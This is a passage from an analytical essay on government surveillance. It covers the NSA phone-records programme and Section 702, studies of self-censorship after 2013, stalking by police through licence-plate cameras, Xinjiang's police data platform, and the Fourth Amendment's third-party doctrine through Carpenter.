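In late 2012 the court approved an automated version. The NSA's computers would periodically run the search for every approved seed and put all the results in a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they had no suspicion about the number they typed in, and the NSA could keep the records indefinitely. Analysts could also apply any of the agency's other analytic methods to the database, so the promise to run only subject-based searches did not cover the results. In January 2014 President Obama cut the chain to two steps and told the NSA to get the court's approval for each seed. Under the Board's assumption,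 the shorter chain reduced the phone numbers that one search could reach from 421,875 to 5,625.

### Does surveillance begin with collection or with a search?

Officials argued that the government had not intruded on anyone whose records were stored in a database but not read. They said the protection came from the rules on searching: the written finding of suspicion, the small group of trained analysts, the five-year limit and the ban on suspecting an American solely because of lawful speech or worship. Brand called the programme "a system of numbers with no names attached". Cook wrote that people saw less than 0.0001 percent of individuals' information, and she faulted her colleagues for treating collection as the same as access.

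This argument is stronger than it may sound, because the FBI could already demand one person's call records with a national security letter, which no judge approves. In some respects, an NSA search faced more checks than that. Cook's percentage is less persuasive. In a country of 300 million people, it comes to about 300 people, which is roughly the number of seeds and far below the number of people whose records the searches returned.

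Critics replied that collecting the records in itself creates a power, and that rules limit this power only as long as the government keeps them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Board that "data that does not exist cannot be compromised". A majority of the Board shared the critics' view and listed ways a later government could loosen the rules, such as storing records longer, sharing them more widely or lowering the standard of suspicion. According to press reports the Board cited, other agencies were already pressing the NSA to share its data for investigations of drug trafficking, money laundering and copyright infringement. The Board found no sign that anyone had used the records to harass or blackmail people, but it noted that the government had used surveillance against domestic dissent during the twentieth century.

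There was already some evidence that the NSA did not always follow the rules. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the agency ran an "alert list", which compared incoming records every day with nearly 18,000 phone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 had met the required standard of suspicion. The agency said its staff had understood the court's rules to cover only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", and for six months he made analysts ask the court before they searched any number. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

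Brand took some comfort from this episode, because the government reported its own mistakes and the court had them corrected four years before Snowden. The NSA also found that none of its 275 intelligence reports had come from a search on an unapproved number. But the daily violations had gone on for more than two years, and the court could not have discovered them by itself, because it relied on the agency's description of its own software, which was wrong. The rules can therefore fail without a malicious government, as they did here because of a complicated system and a misunderstanding.

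### The claim of 54 disrupted plots

After the disclosures, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which the phone records or the foreign communications programme had "contributed to a success story". Supporters of the programmes soon described these as 54 plots that the NSA had stopped. The Board found that only 12 involved the phone records. It examined those 12 using classified material and sorted them by what the records had contributed, with some cases falling into more than one category.

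| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Helped the FBI rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown terrorism suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The government chose these cases, so the selection should have favoured the programme. One of the best known was the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan about mixing explosives, and the FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi. This was a success, but it came from reading a foreign target's email. The phone records contributed one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI had already identified.

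The only case involving an unknown suspect was that of Basaaly Moalin in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it connected with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 Moalin and three others were convicted of sending the group money. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, since his number had already come up in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record upheld the convictions but held that the phone programme had violated the surveillance statute. It added that the record did not support any impression officials' public statements had given that the programme played an important part in the case.

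Cook thought her colleagues had used the wrong test. In her view, a tool that lets investigators rule out an American connection and move on has some value, and so does confirmation from a separate source. The Board accepted that "peace of mind" was worth something but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records.

Defenders also argued that the programme might have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between Khalid al-Mihdhar and an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was phoning from San Diego, and a database of American calls would have shown where he was. The Board replied that the NSA had the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked phone companies for any calls to it. The Board seems right about what the law allowed, but it assumed that someone would have thought to make the request.

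Brand also argued that the records might prove useful only when the next large plot came. Much of the case against the programme was also an argument for insurance, because critics asked the public to guard against an abuse that had not happened. Both dangers are hard to estimate, but by 2014 the programme had run for more than seven years under the court's orders without producing any warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. The Board concluded that the programme had made no concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to the United States, and recommended ending it.

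Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a number the court had approved. The new programme was narrower, but in 2017 the agency still received more than 530 million records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. According to the Board's 2020 report, the new programme cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports from it, and only two contained information that the FBI did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one of these and took no further action, while the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA had shut the programme down before the Board's report, after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive.

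A British review was much more favourable to bulk powers. In 2016 David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about 60 cases with a small security-cleared team. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* found a proven operational case for three powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring phone and internet metadata in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. It found a distinct but still unproven case for a fourth, hacking into many devices at once. Anderson judged that other methods were often slower, more dangerous or less effective, and sometimes more intrusive.

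The second of those powers closely resembles the American phone programme, so the two reviews do conflict. This may be partly because they addressed different questions. Anderson asked whether the powers were useful and whether anything else could do the same job, and left Parliament to decide whether they justified the loss of privacy. The American board made that judgment itself. British agencies also used their phone data for more purposes, including counter-espionage, whereas the NSA could use its records only against terrorism. Anderson's finding is good evidence that bulk metadata can help an agency that uses it widely, but critics of the American programme feared such wide use.

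### Section 702 and Americans' messages

The second programme that Snowden revealed rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. It lets the government collect the content of communications, such as emails and calls, from American companies. The targets must be people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents and whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the surveillance court, which can approve them for up to a year but does not approve individual targets.

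Section 702 is not bulk collection in the same sense as the phone programme, because the agencies choose each target. Still, the official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. A target need not be a suspected terrorist or criminal, only someone whose communications are likely to contain foreign intelligence.

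Amina, a hypothetical woman in Detroit, often emails her cousin in Lahore, an engineer at a phone company. The NSA targets him to learn about Pakistan's phone network. When it collects his messages, it also gets Amina's emails to him, a practice the agencies call incidental collection. Two years later, an FBI agent receives a vague tip about a charity where Amina volunteers. If the NSA has passed the cousin's messages to the FBI, the agent can search them for Amina's email address and read what she wrote. To get the same emails from her provider, the agent would normally need a warrant.

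Critics call it a backdoor search when agents search collected messages for an American without a warrant. Intelligence agencies say that requiring a warrant would badly slow urgent investigations, and that the government has already collected the messages lawfully. In 2024 Congress did not require a warrant but wrote internal checks into law. Agents must record a reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the searches. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians or journalists.

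The official count of searches using Americans' details has fallen sharply, according to figures in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total rose 34 percent in the last year, which ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, described as a slight increase. It was still 94 percent lower than in 2022. Much of the fall came before the 2024 law, which mostly wrote down rules the FBI had already adopted. The Oversight Board found in a review that the FBI had followed the search rules 98.5 percent of the time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The Board also raised the concern that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches.

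However, the count left out some searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that agents could use a filter in an FBI system to pick a foreign target, list everyone who had communicated with that target, and open the messages of anyone on the list. The FBI did not count these as searches or apply the rules to them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, told Congress that the true number of searches "may be much higher" (Goitein 2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of the filtered searches would probably have met the standard, but conceded that nobody has the data to check. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that such filtering counts as a search when agents use it to find information about Americans. The administration planned to appeal, and the ruling remains secret.

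The 2024 law also illustrates the critics' worry about later governments. It widened the definition of the companies that must help with collection, reportedly to reach data centres, but its wording was broad enough that critics thought it might cover landlords or coffee shops. The Biden administration promised to use the wider definition only for the kind of business that had prompted it. Senator Mark Warner tried but failed to write that limit into law. The Trump administration has made no such promise. There is no public evidence that it has used the definition more widely, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that little is known about the definition's effect.

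There is better evidence that Section 702 is useful than that the phone records are. The Zazi case shows that reading a foreign target's email can uncover a planned attack. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). It also credits the law with stopping an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) says the law has also produced intelligence on fentanyl smuggling and on Americans held hostage abroad.

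The 60 percent figure measures how often analysts use the information, but gives little indication of how much of it they could have obtained in other ways. It is also of little use in the dispute over warrants, because most of the value could come from reading foreigners' messages without searching for Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses a case in which a federal judge held that some searches for Americans required a warrant. The reform that privacy groups want would protect only Americans, so the agencies could still search for foreigners' names as they do now.

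### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired for the first time at the end of June 12, 2026, a day after the House rejected an extension. CBS News reported that Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

Collection continued after the expiry repealed the statute, because Congress had written a transition rule that keeps any existing order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year authorization in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still hand over communications under their existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so, and the court can still supervise the agencies and punish companies that refuse. Some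 commentators expected companies to resist, but when an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court ruled that directives issued under it remained binding.

The government can no longer seek a new authorization. The current one runs until March 17, 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages they want to collect inside the United States, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly do this for 350,000 people, many of whom would not meet the standard. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

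Congress had not renewed Section 702 as of December 4, 2026. Republicans had lost the November elections but still controlled both chambers, and supporters of the law in both parties wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal passed next year would be "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against Total Information Awareness, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On November 12 the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other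 organisations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. On November 18 the negotiators had still not decided whether to include it.

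## What harm does monitoring do to people who are never charged?

Hardly any of the people whose phone records the NSA stored were ever charged or even questioned by an officer. Critics argue that monitoring can still harm such people in four ways: they may censor themselves, their combined records may reveal things they chose not to tell, insiders may search the data for their own ends, and agencies may use it for new purposes. Court records document misuse by insiders in some detail, but researchers have to infer self-censorship from changes in what people read and search for.

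### Self-censorship after June 2013

The disclosures of June 2013 created something close to an experiment, because millions of people learned at about the same time that the US government might be monitoring what they did online. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries before and after that month. The terms included words that the Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media and about 50 fairly neutral terms for comparison. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was.

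The Brennan Center reports that Americans' searches for terms that might interest the government, such as "dirty bomb", fell by about 5 percent. According to Priceonomics, a data journalism site, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", although users abroad did. This suggests that Americans were worried about their government rather than about embarrassment in general.

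The effect on searches was small. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, called online claims that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Google Trends, the source of the data, doesn't publish the number of searches, only each term's share of all searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A term's score can therefore fall merely because people are searching more for other things.

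Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, worked with actual counts. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the department's terrorism keywords, such as "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. A chilling effect is the lawyers' name for what he was looking for, which is people giving up lawful behaviour out of fear. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, but a general decline in traffic could have caused that. Penney therefore fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it:

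views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The number c measures the sudden jump or drop, and d measures the change in slope. Penney also added a term for Wikipedia's total traffic.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Share of May 2013 views | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −853,586 | 29% | Still rising slightly |
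| The same without "Hamas" | −540,318 | 18% | Growth became decline |
| The 31 that raters found most sensitive | −262,075 | 27% | Growth became decline |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | −1,099 (not significant) | Under 1% | Slight rise (not significant) |

The page on Hamas had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. That spike comes near the end of the period, so it tilts the second line upwards and lowers its starting point. This exaggerates the sudden drop and hides any later decline. Penney had good reason to remove the page, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on removing it.

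*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, points out that the counts cover only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift probably explains little of the fall in June, because the pages on security agencies lost no readers. A bigger worry is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent more people to pages about terrorism than to pages about government agencies, and part of the fall may be that interest wearing off.

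Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign of a chilling effect because it was higher than the other ratings. But it is below the midpoint, so the average respondent leaned slightly towards reading about the topic anyway. He also cites contrary research. A study of Bing searches and of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, found that people changed their behaviour immediately but soon drifted back. An experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform.

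A short-lived drop therefore seems likely, but a lasting one has not been proven. The averages could hide larger changes among people with more to fear. The Brennan Center lists journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims among the groups that have substantially changed how they work and live.

The NSA began collecting phone records in 2001, but the drop came when the public found out. An official could therefore answer critics by arguing that secrecy prevents this harm. That argument would justify hiding any surveillance programme, and voters cannot judge a programme that they don't know exists.

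### Facts that reveal more in combination

The law professor Daniel Solove argues that privacy covers several different interests, including an interest in not having scattered facts about oneself put together. He calls the harm of combining them aggregation. His widely read essay *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (Solove, 2007) responds to the many people who say they have nothing to hide, meaning that monitoring threatens nobody unless it uncovers a crime, and that nobody has a right to keep a crime private. Solove thinks this argument mistakes privacy for secrecy about wrongdoing.

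*Why Privacy Matters Even If You Have "Nothing to Hide"* (Solove, 2011) describes a shopper who buys a wig and a book about cancer. Either purchase could mean many things, but together they suggest that the shopper is having chemotherapy. The odds formula from the base-rate problem shows why. Suppose that one adult in 500 is having chemotherapy, and that these patients are 20 times as likely as other people to buy such a book and 50 times as likely to buy a wig.

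| What the records show | Odds that the shopper is having chemotherapy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| The book | 20 to 499 | 4% |
| The wig | 50 to 499 | 9% |
| Both | 1,000 to 499 | 67% |

Suppose a woman buys a book about cancer from one shop and a wig from another. Neither shop learns much from its own sale, and she agreed only to the two purchases. Someone who holds both records can guess fairly well at her health. One such guess in three would still be wrong, because the shopper might be an actor whose mother is ill. Solove calls this kind of error distortion. He also objects that people usually cannot see or correct what an agency holds about them, and that the agency may reuse the data for purposes they never agreed to.

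Solove also answers a stronger version of the argument, which holds that most people would lose little if a few officials, or only a computer, saw a few facts about them, and that the search might save lives. Ann Bartow, another law professor, had complained that his account of privacy lacked "dead bodies". He replied that privacy harms often resemble pollution, which builds up from many small acts that seem harmless one at a time. The comparison is fair, but regulators can measure pollution and its effects on health, and nobody has a comparable measure for aggregation. Aggregation also helps investigators, who link records because several weak clues add up to a strong one. A law that stopped all aggregation would also stop the detectives who looked for one car near several burglaries.

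### Does it matter if only a computer reads the records?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, responded to worries about exposure in a 2005 *Washington Post* article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", arguing that a computer is not a sentient being and that, by sifting the data first, it keeps most private information from human readers. *Talking Sense on Spying*, in the conservative magazine City Journal, likewise says that a computer cannot eavesdrop because it doesn't know what anyone is saying.

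Critics sometimes overlook Posner's point that if an agency must search a million emails, most people would rather have a program discard 999,000 of them than have officers read them all. It is also hard to say what someone has lost if software scans their message, finds nothing, deletes its copy and leaves no trace.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier observes in *Surveillance by Algorithm* that people undress in front of a dog without embarrassment because the dog does not understand what it sees and can't tell anyone. A computer, however, can remember everything and report it to a person later. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in an essay that it is a mistake to judge an invasion of privacy by how intelligent the observer is. This seems right, since a simple keyword filter can bring an officer to someone's door.

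Posner's argument depends heavily on the phrase "as such", which leaves out what happens after the scan. In practice, agencies seldom discard the records a scan passes over. The law professor Jack Balkin predicted on his blog, Balkinization (2005), that computers would keep data by default because storing it costs less than deciding what to delete. A later government can then look at records that today's program ignored, as critics said of the NSA's stored phone records. A scan can also refer many innocent people to human investigators, about 2 million in the base-rate example. And a person who is afraid to read a Wikipedia page avoids it whether an officer or a program is watching.

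### Officers who search for their own ends

Marci Bakely, who lives in Jefferson, Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she had been. He was the police chief of a small town 15 miles away. She put up cameras around her house and took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for a tracker. In July 2024 he admitted in a text message that he had used a "Flock camera", and said he would never look again.

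Flock Safety, whose plate readers the Border Patrol also used for a time, says its more than 120,000 cameras record 20 billion scans a month. An officer with a login can search for a plate without a warrant to see where the car has been. Bakely later found logs on a public website showing that Steffman had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that he was still stalking her. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died before his trial.

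The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026) found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes, and 46 of those cases involved Flock. In 26 cases, police or prosecutors said the officers were watching wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they hoped to meet. Wisconsin prosecutors have charged an officer whom investigators accuse of checking whether his girlfriend had been to an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty. A California jury convicted a former sheriff's deputy of stalking and nine other charges, and he received six years in prison. An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day but faced no charge, because the state has no specific crime of misusing a plate reader.

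Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, regards some misuse as inevitable, and the company says offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 accused officers are about one in 3,000 of those users. David Ulevitch, whose firm invests in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number" and credited the company with exposing them, since every search leaves a record. In August 2026, Flock's new auditing tool caught an officer in Shively, Kentucky, according to KQ2, a local television station. Police accuse him of tracking his former girlfriend with more than 2,000 searches (Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026)), and she already had a protection order against him.

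One in 3,000 is a minimum, however, and the true rate is unknown. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the stalking cases, and most were discovered because victims complained. The logs are hard to check because officers can write almost anything as the reason for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches.

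The institute, which is suing two cities over their cameras, also keeps a wider list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), on automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). It had 170 incidents in late August 2026 and has since grown to 279, including camera errors and wrongful stops as well as misuse by officers. Much of the growth is probably due to reporters and police chiefs starting to look for cases. Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, counted 57 of the first 170 in Georgia. Misusing plate data is a specific crime there, so the high count may not mean that Georgia's officers behave worse than those in other states.

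The harm to these people is severe and unusually hard to escape. Some of the women began driving relatives' cars, and one did not leave her house for a week. Someone followed by a stranger can go to the police, but as Bakely asked, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?"

### Protesters, pupils and loud music

Officers have also searched the network for political gatherings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants cities to shut the cameras down, obtained logs of more than 12 million Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025. EFF (2025) found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests, often giving "protest" as the only reason. Tulsa police ran at least 38. Three agencies searched dozens of times for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that uses civil disobedience. In a separate analysis,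 EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used language in their searches that perpetuated stereotypes about Romani people.

Some of the protest searches protected protesters, as when police in Kansas followed up a tip about someone who planned to harm them. Others may have concerned real crimes that the officer did not name. The hundreds of protest searches are also a tiny fraction of the 12 million total, although the count includes only those where the officer mentioned a protest, and officers gave a reason as vague as "investigation" for about 20 percent of all searches. The logs are good evidence that police can easily find out who drove to a demonstration, but they don't reliably show how often police do so because of its politics.

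Function creep is easier to demonstrate, because officers recorded the new purposes of their searches. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils really lived in the district, which was more than half of their plate searches. Some covered over 5,800 camera networks across the country. EFF also found agencies that looked up job applicants, and 26 that ran searches because of noise complaints. The Institute for Justice reports that a Texas deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion, at the request of her abusive partner.

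Each of these agencies could offer some justification. Buford's schools are sought after, and parents who lie about their address take places from local families. But a nationwide search also shows where the family worships, whom they visit at night and when they see a doctor. Ridgeland, Mississippi, now has more than 50 cameras, about one for every 500 residents, and access to tens of thousands elsewhere. A former police chief there defended the cameras as no different from an officer writing down plates, but no town could afford that many officers, and few would assign them to loud music cases.

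### Xinjiang's police app

The most extreme documented case is in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and officers' own reports, and flags people it rates as potentially threatening. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, obtained the phone app that connects officers to the platform. Human Rights Watch and Cure53, a German security firm, spent 14 months reverse engineering the app to find out what it did, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy on Uyghurs*.

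Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the app prompted officers to record details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It listed 36 types of people as deserving attention, including those who seldom mixed with their neighbours, often avoided using the front door or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". People could also be flagged for using too much electricity, a phone registered to somebody else or any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. All this behaviour was ordinary and peaceful. Much of the logic seems to have been crude. For example, one rule required police to investigate anyone driving a car registered to another person.

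When the police data programme in Xinjiang flagged someone, officers questioned the person, looked through their phone and reported back. Police detained some of those flagged and sent them to political education camps, where the authorities held people without charge or trial. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees and concluded that the programme selected people arbitrarily. One woman, whom the group calls Ms. T, was sent to a camp for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number, and Human Rights Watch reached her sister when it called that number.

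China's government says that the camps were vocational training centres and that its campaign prevented terrorism. The threat was real, and a bombing at a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital, killed dozens of people in 2014. But the threat does not explain why a call from a sister was grounds for detention.

China's leaders had decided on mass detention, and the platform helped carry it out in a region with no independent court or press to stop it. The case therefore does not show that linking records leads a democracy towards camps. An American flagged by a plate reader may be searched or arrested, as Schott and Gutierrez Lugo were, but can sue and talk to reporters. Much of what the public knows about Flock comes from logs that officials had to release, whereas outsiders learned the Chinese platform's rules by taking apart a copy of its software.

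The case shows that such a system needs only ordinary records and simple rules. Its inputs were phone records, vehicle data and electricity use, which every rich country also collects. Accuracy alone is a poor safeguard, because what counts as a false positive depends on whom the government is seeking. If it seeks devout Muslims, a more accurate system will lead it to detain more innocent people.

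### Security as a condition of liberty

Crime and terrorism also stop people from living as they choose. A woman who stays in after dark because of a violent neighbour has lost more freedom than a man who avoids a Wikipedia page for fear of being monitored. Langley defends Flock by citing the case of a girl in Tennessee whose abductor police caught with the help of its cameras. In *Against a Crude Balance*, the legal writer Benjamin Wittes (2016) argues that liberty and security depend on each other even as each threatens the other, a relationship he calls a "hostile symbiosis".

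The philosopher Henry Shue argued that all rights depend on security, because nobody can fully enjoy any right if others can credibly threaten them with murder or a beating for using it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took up that claim in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009). If Shue is right, nobody can defend liberty by treating security as a lesser value that a brave society would do without.

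In a 2003 article, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, Waldron criticised the usual picture of liberty and security as weights on a pair of scales. He did not deny that new dangers might justify new limits on liberty, but he argued that the picture hides several questions, including who loses liberty and who gains security. People seldom give up some of their own liberty for more of their own security. More often, a majority gains some security while a minority loses liberty, as Muslims in Western countries did after 2001, and adding up the gains and losses does not make that fair.

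The picture also leaves out the power that a government gains when it limits liberty. People need security against their own officials as well as against criminals, so a measure can reduce both liberty and security for some people. For example, the cameras may have made Georgia's roads safer on average, but they made Bakely less safe from an armed police officer.

Waldron's remaining, practical objection is that people who picture a balance between liberty and security tend to assume that when liberty goes down, security must go up. But the government may only be reassuring the public, or itself, that it is doing something. The NSA's phone programme shows why the assumption is unsafe, since the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not find one plot that the programme had disrupted. Macdonald's *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy* (2009) also finds the image of balance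 flawed, both as a trade-off and as a set of scales.

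## When may American police use records that companies hold?

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police in the United States normally need a warrant to search a house. A judge issues one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. For most of the past 50 years, though, police have not needed a warrant to get bank statements or phone bills. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. This third-party doctrine may have allowed a Border Patrol analyst to look into Kyle Olson's finances without asking a judge. The doctrine has been shrinking since 2018, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) almost entirely removed phone location records from it.

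### Bank records and dialled numbers

The doctrine grew out of a test that had expanded privacy protection. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a microphone on the outside of a phone booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Under the test that courts took from the case, police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

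In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of making untaxed whiskey. They used subpoenas that no judge had reviewed to get copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these papers because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily, their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he had taken the risk that the banks would pass it to the government.

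In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a Baltimore woman was getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police suspected Michael Smith and asked the phone company to record the numbers he dialled from home. The record showed that he called her, and it helped to convict him. The Supreme Court ruled that recording the numbers was not a search, reasoning that callers know they are giving them to the company, which needs them to connect the calls. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that nobody really chooses to risk the company sharing the numbers with police when a telephone is a necessity.

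Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has long defended the third-party doctrine by arguing that without it, criminals could use companies' services to hide the part of a crime that used to take place in public. Smith's case fits this argument well. To harass his victim in person, Smith would have had to go to her house, where a police officer could have watched him without a warrant, but the telephone let him do it from home.

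Congress restored some protection. Since 1978, federal agencies have usually had to make a formal demand for bank records and tell the customer. Since 1986, police have needed a court order to record dialled numbers. Both rules require much less than probable cause.

### Carpenter and the mosaic theory

Police can watch a car on a public road without a warrant, since anyone can see where it goes. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court let officers use a radio beeper to help them follow one. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had instead attached a GPS tracker to a car and left it to record every trip for four weeks. The Court ruled narrowly, on the ground that officers had physically interfered with the car. But five of the nine justices also thought that such tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though every trip took place in public.

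Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. Under it, many observations together can be a search even if none would be one alone. It resembles the harm Solove calls aggregation, which he illustrated with the wig and the book about cancer. A month of a car's movements may show that its owner visits a clinic every Tuesday and has stopped attending church, which no single sighting could show. Justice Samuel Alito added in *Jones* that following a suspect for weeks used to cost so much that police seldom did it, and that people had come to rely on that.

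The Court extended this reasoning to company records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). To find out where a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, had been, police got records of the masts his phone had connected to, using a court order that required less than probable cause. One company supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day, which showed his phone near the shops that had been robbed. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search and generally required a warrant.

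Chief Justice John Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. First, mast records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Second, people do not really share these records, because they can hardly live without a phone today and the phone contacts the masts automatically. The ruling made Marshall's objection law, at least for mobile phones.

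The Court did not explain why the line should fall at seven days or say whether police could obtain six days of records without a warrant. The mosaic theory has always had this weakness. If collecting one day of records is not a search but collecting 28 days is, then adding some particular day makes a warrantless request unlawful, and an officer cannot know which. In *Chatrie*, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal investigators could each use the full allowance. It is also unclear how to count different kinds of records together. Three days of phone locations, three days of license-plate readings and a month of card payments might reveal more than a week of cell-tower records, although no single request looks excessive.

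### The geofence warrant in Chatrie

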